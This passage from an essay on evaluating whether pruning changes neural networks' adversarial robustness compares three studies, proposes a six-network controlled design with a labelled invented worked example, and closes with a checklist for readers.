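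In a transfer test in the same paper, the dense and pruned ResNet56 networks each scored higher than the other on adversarial images made for the other. On images made for the dense network, the pruned one scored 32.73% and the dense one 21.60%. On images made for the pruned network, the dense one scored 33.91% and the pruned one 25.28%. The first pair of scores alone could be misread as an 11-point benefit from pruning.

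The most direct evidence that removal itself affects robustness comes from deleting one filter at a time without retraining. For about 80% of filters, deletion raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than a point, and training can't explain those gains. But the 80% includes gains of any size, and FGSM may have become less effective without the network becoming more robust.

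On ImageNet, the pruned ResNet50 gained 1.14 points on corrupted images and 3.15 on clean ones after 12 epochs of fine-tuning. A gain that large on clean images makes it plausible that more training could have improved the dense network too.

The evidence supports the conclusion that some lightly pruned networks did better under FGSM, but not the general claim that pruning is a defence, because VGG16 got worse and FGSM was the only gradient attack used. Piras and colleagues also consider results from structured pruning and FGSM alone potentially unreliable.

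### The controls side by side

| Control | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Jordao and Pedrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Parent | Parent | Parent; for ResNet56, also the pruned shape trained from scratch |
| Total training | MNIST: parent 10 epochs, pruned network 20 | MNIST: parent 50,000 steps, plus retraining after every round | Pruned networks have 200 extra epochs on CIFAR-10, 12 on ImageNet |
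| Augmentation | None described | None described in the main paper | Same before and after pruning |
| Structure | Weights or filters, ranked across layers | Weights, equal shares per layer | Filters, layers or both |
| Amount removed | 94–98% of weights; 60–75% of filters | A range, up to extreme sparsity | 10% of filters in the ResNet56 example |
| Attack | FGSM, PGD, black-box | FGSM, randomized FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | FGSM, occlusion, image changes |
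| Budgets | Three for FGSM | One for FGSM (0.1) | 8/255 in the tables, several in a figure |
| Metric | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy; mean perturbation | Change in accuracy |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Ten networks per CIFAR-10 architecture | None reported |

(For CIFAR-10, Wang's results carry the same budget labels as for MNIST, 0.1 to 0.3, but the accompanying text uses a budget of 8, presumably out of 255. The labels may be a copying error.)

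### What could explain the disagreement

No study has tested the possible causes against each other, so the explanations here are inferences. The most plausible is that the studies pruned different amounts. Jordao and Pedrini pruned lightly and mostly saw robustness improve. Wang and colleagues reported only heavily pruned networks and saw it decline. Guo and colleagues covered a wide range and saw it improve, then decline as pruning increased. If this explanation is right, the three groups largely measured different parts of the same curve. The later PGD results of Merkle and colleagues have a similar shape.

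The sparse LeNet-300-100 was still more robust to FGSM at 98% sparsity, so the threshold must also depend on the architecture or the pruning method. Removing weights gradually, as Guo's team did, may also do less damage than Wang's one-step pruning.

Extra training is a weaker explanation for the conflict, because all three groups retrained their networks and still disagreed. But it could account for part of the gains in Guo's experiments, where sparser networks received more training.

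The three studies also provide almost no evidence on how pruning changes a normally trained network's resistance to a strong attack. The favourable studies used weak attacks rather than PGD, and Wang's PGD budget left no accuracy to compare.

### Six runs that separate the causes

A new comparison needs six networks. In this table, $T$ is the number of steps used to train the parent, and $R$ is the number used to retrain the pruned network.

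| Run | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dense parent | $T$ |
| B | Copy of A with no weights removed | $T + R$ |
| C | Copy of A, pruned and retrained | $T + R$ |
| D | Size-matched dense network, trained from scratch | $T + R$ |
| E | Copy of A with randomly chosen weights removed, as many from each layer as in C | $T + R$ |
| F | A with C's final mask applied and no retraining | $T$ |

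Runs B, C and E need the matched retraining described earlier. If C loses its weights over several rounds, E should lose its own over the same rounds. With each letter standing for that network's robust accuracy, the differences are:

| Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| B − A | Extra training |
| C − B | Compression, at equal training |
| C − D | The benefit of starting from a large network |
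| C − E | The rule for choosing which weights to remove |
| C − F | Retraining after removal |

The usual comparison, C − A, splits in two different ways:

$$C - A = (B - A) + (C - B) = (F - A) + (C - F).$$

The first separates the effect of extra training from the effect of removing weights, as before. The second separates the immediate damage from the later recovery, but without B it can't show how the same retraining would have affected a dense network.

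D is easy to build for filter pruning, because a dense network can have the same shape as C. When pruning removes single weights instead, D has to be narrower than the parent, at about $\sqrt{1-s}$ times its width for a sparsity of $s$, or 32% at 90% sparsity. In that case, C − D mixes the effect of starting large with the effect of having a sparse arrangement. Training a network with C's mask from new random weights would separate the two effects.

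E matters because a complicated pruning rule may add little over a simple one, and Piras and colleagues found that papers proposing complicated rules rarely made that comparison. E keeps the same share of weights in each layer as C, so C − E measures only the effect of the rule's choice of weights within each layer. Testing how a method divides the removal between layers would require another mask that removes the same share of weights from every layer.

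The closest published design is that of Jin and colleagues. They ran versions of A to E, but measured only clean error.

A study to explain why the three papers conflict should use normally trained networks at several sparsity levels, from about 10% to 98%. It should choose PGD budgets at which A scores roughly 75%, 50% and 25%, then check the results with AutoAttack. If differences in sparsity explain the conflict, C − B will be positive at low sparsity and negative at high sparsity. If training explains Guo's gains, B's score will rise along with C's, and C's advantage at low sparsity will disappear. If weak attacks explain those gains, C will outperform B under FGSM but not under AutoAttack.

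### A worked example

These numbers are invented. They describe an adversarially trained network at 90% sparsity, averaged over five seeds.

| Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: parent | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| B: parent, trained longer | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| C: pruned and retrained | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| D: small dense network | 80.0% | 43.5% |
| E: random mask | 83.0% | 45.5% |
| F: pruned, not retrained | 61.0% | 18.0% |

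A study with only A and C would report that pruning raised both clean and robust accuracy, the latter by 1.5 points. B changes the conclusion. Extra training added 3.0 points, and compression took away 1.5 of them:

$$\underbrace{47.5 - 46.0}_{+1.5} = \underbrace{(49.0 - 46.0)}_{+3.0} + \underbrace{(47.5 - 49.0)}_{-1.5}.$$

If the extra training had left B at 46.0%, the same pruned network would have shown a compression benefit of 1.5 points. A and C would have been the same in either case, so even careful testing of those two networks could not reveal which case applied.

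C scores 4.0 points higher than D, so an engineer who needs a small network should prune a large one. An engineer with room for the full network should deploy B, the full network trained for longer. Using the pruning rule instead of random removal adds 2.0 points, and retraining recovers 29.5 points.

The experimenter also has to check whether C − B could be due to chance. If the differences across the five seeds have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% interval is $-1.5 \pm 1.0$, which excludes zero. With three seeds and the same standard deviation, it would be $-1.5 \pm 2.0$, which includes zero.

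A looser rule would give a more confident answer than three seeds can support. Jin and colleagues, for example, treat two results as different if the average difference over three runs is at least one standard deviation from zero. If they mean the standard deviation of the three differences, and those differences are normally distributed, the rule would wrongly find a difference between equally good methods about 23% of the time.

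### With a small budget

Suppose the parent trains for $T = 100$ epochs and retraining takes $R = 50$. Because B, C and E start from copies of A, the full design takes $2T + 4R = 400$ epochs per seed. D's epochs take less compute because it is smaller. F needs no training.

Running only A, B, C and F takes $T + 2R = 200$ epochs per seed, or 1,000 epochs for five seeds at one sparsity level. These four runs are enough to answer the central question of whether compression changes robustness at equal training, so they should be the last ones cut.

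The reduced study can't establish whether pruning a large network beats training a small one without D, or attribute its results to the pruning rule without E. It also can't identify a threshold from one sparsity level or support a claim about networks in general from one architecture.

Another way to save compute is to train one parent and retrain five copies each of B and C from it, with different random seeds. This takes 600 epochs, the same as three complete seeds. The interval would be narrower, but it would apply only to that parent, which may be unusually good or bad. Three separate parents are better for a claim about pruning, even if the result is inconclusive.

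The attacks can also take less compute if PGD runs on all 10,000 test images and AutoAttack runs on only 1,000, the same ones for every network. If AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of B and C by similar amounts on those 1,000 images, PGD probably gives a fair comparison on the rest. AutoAttack alone on 1,000 images would be too imprecise for an effect this small, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points if two networks' results differ on 15% of images.

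### How existing guidance compares

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) covers how to evaluate pruning in general. Jordao and Pedrini cite it when they treat a clean-accuracy difference of less than one percentage point as negligible. The paper does not cover attack strength, perturbation budgets or robust accuracy, so a robustness study that followed it would still need those controls.

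*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist of common mistakes in testing networks against attacks. It calls the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and warns against simply following it to design or judge a test. The list describes common flaws as of 18 February 2019, before AutoAttack existed. It can help an experimenter attack all six networks properly, but it doesn't explain how to build them. An experimenter needs a matched training run, a size-matched network and a random mask only when comparing two networks to find a cause.

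The benchmark of Piras and colleagues is the most specific of the three. Submitting a method takes three steps:

1. Describe when the method prunes and how it chooses what to remove.
2. Run the benchmark's evaluation code on the pruned networks.
3. Open a request in the online repository with the description and results.

The team then evaluates the submission and updates the leaderboard. This process doesn't include B, D, E or F, repeated seeds, or a count of training steps. The benchmark's published parent scores cover A for methods that prune after training. If each submission also included B, the ranking of pruned networks would provide evidence about pruning itself.

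### A checklist for readers

A reader can ask these questions of any paper that claims compression changed a network's robustness:

- Is the dense network the parent or a smaller network, and is it any good compared with published results?
- Did a dense network get the same total training, with the same schedule, augmentation and objective?
- How many weights are left, which layers did they come from, and did the method remove single weights or whole filters?
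- Did the researchers attack each network directly, with something at least as strong as well-tuned PGD?
- Does at least one budget leave the dense network with a middling score?
- Does the paper give clean and robust accuracy for every network?
- How many independent pairs of networks did the researchers train, and is the difference larger than the variation between pairs?
- Did they choose the sparsity level and pruning method before looking at the test results?

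If the answer to the second question is no, the paper may still show that one network is more robust than the other, but not that compression caused the difference.
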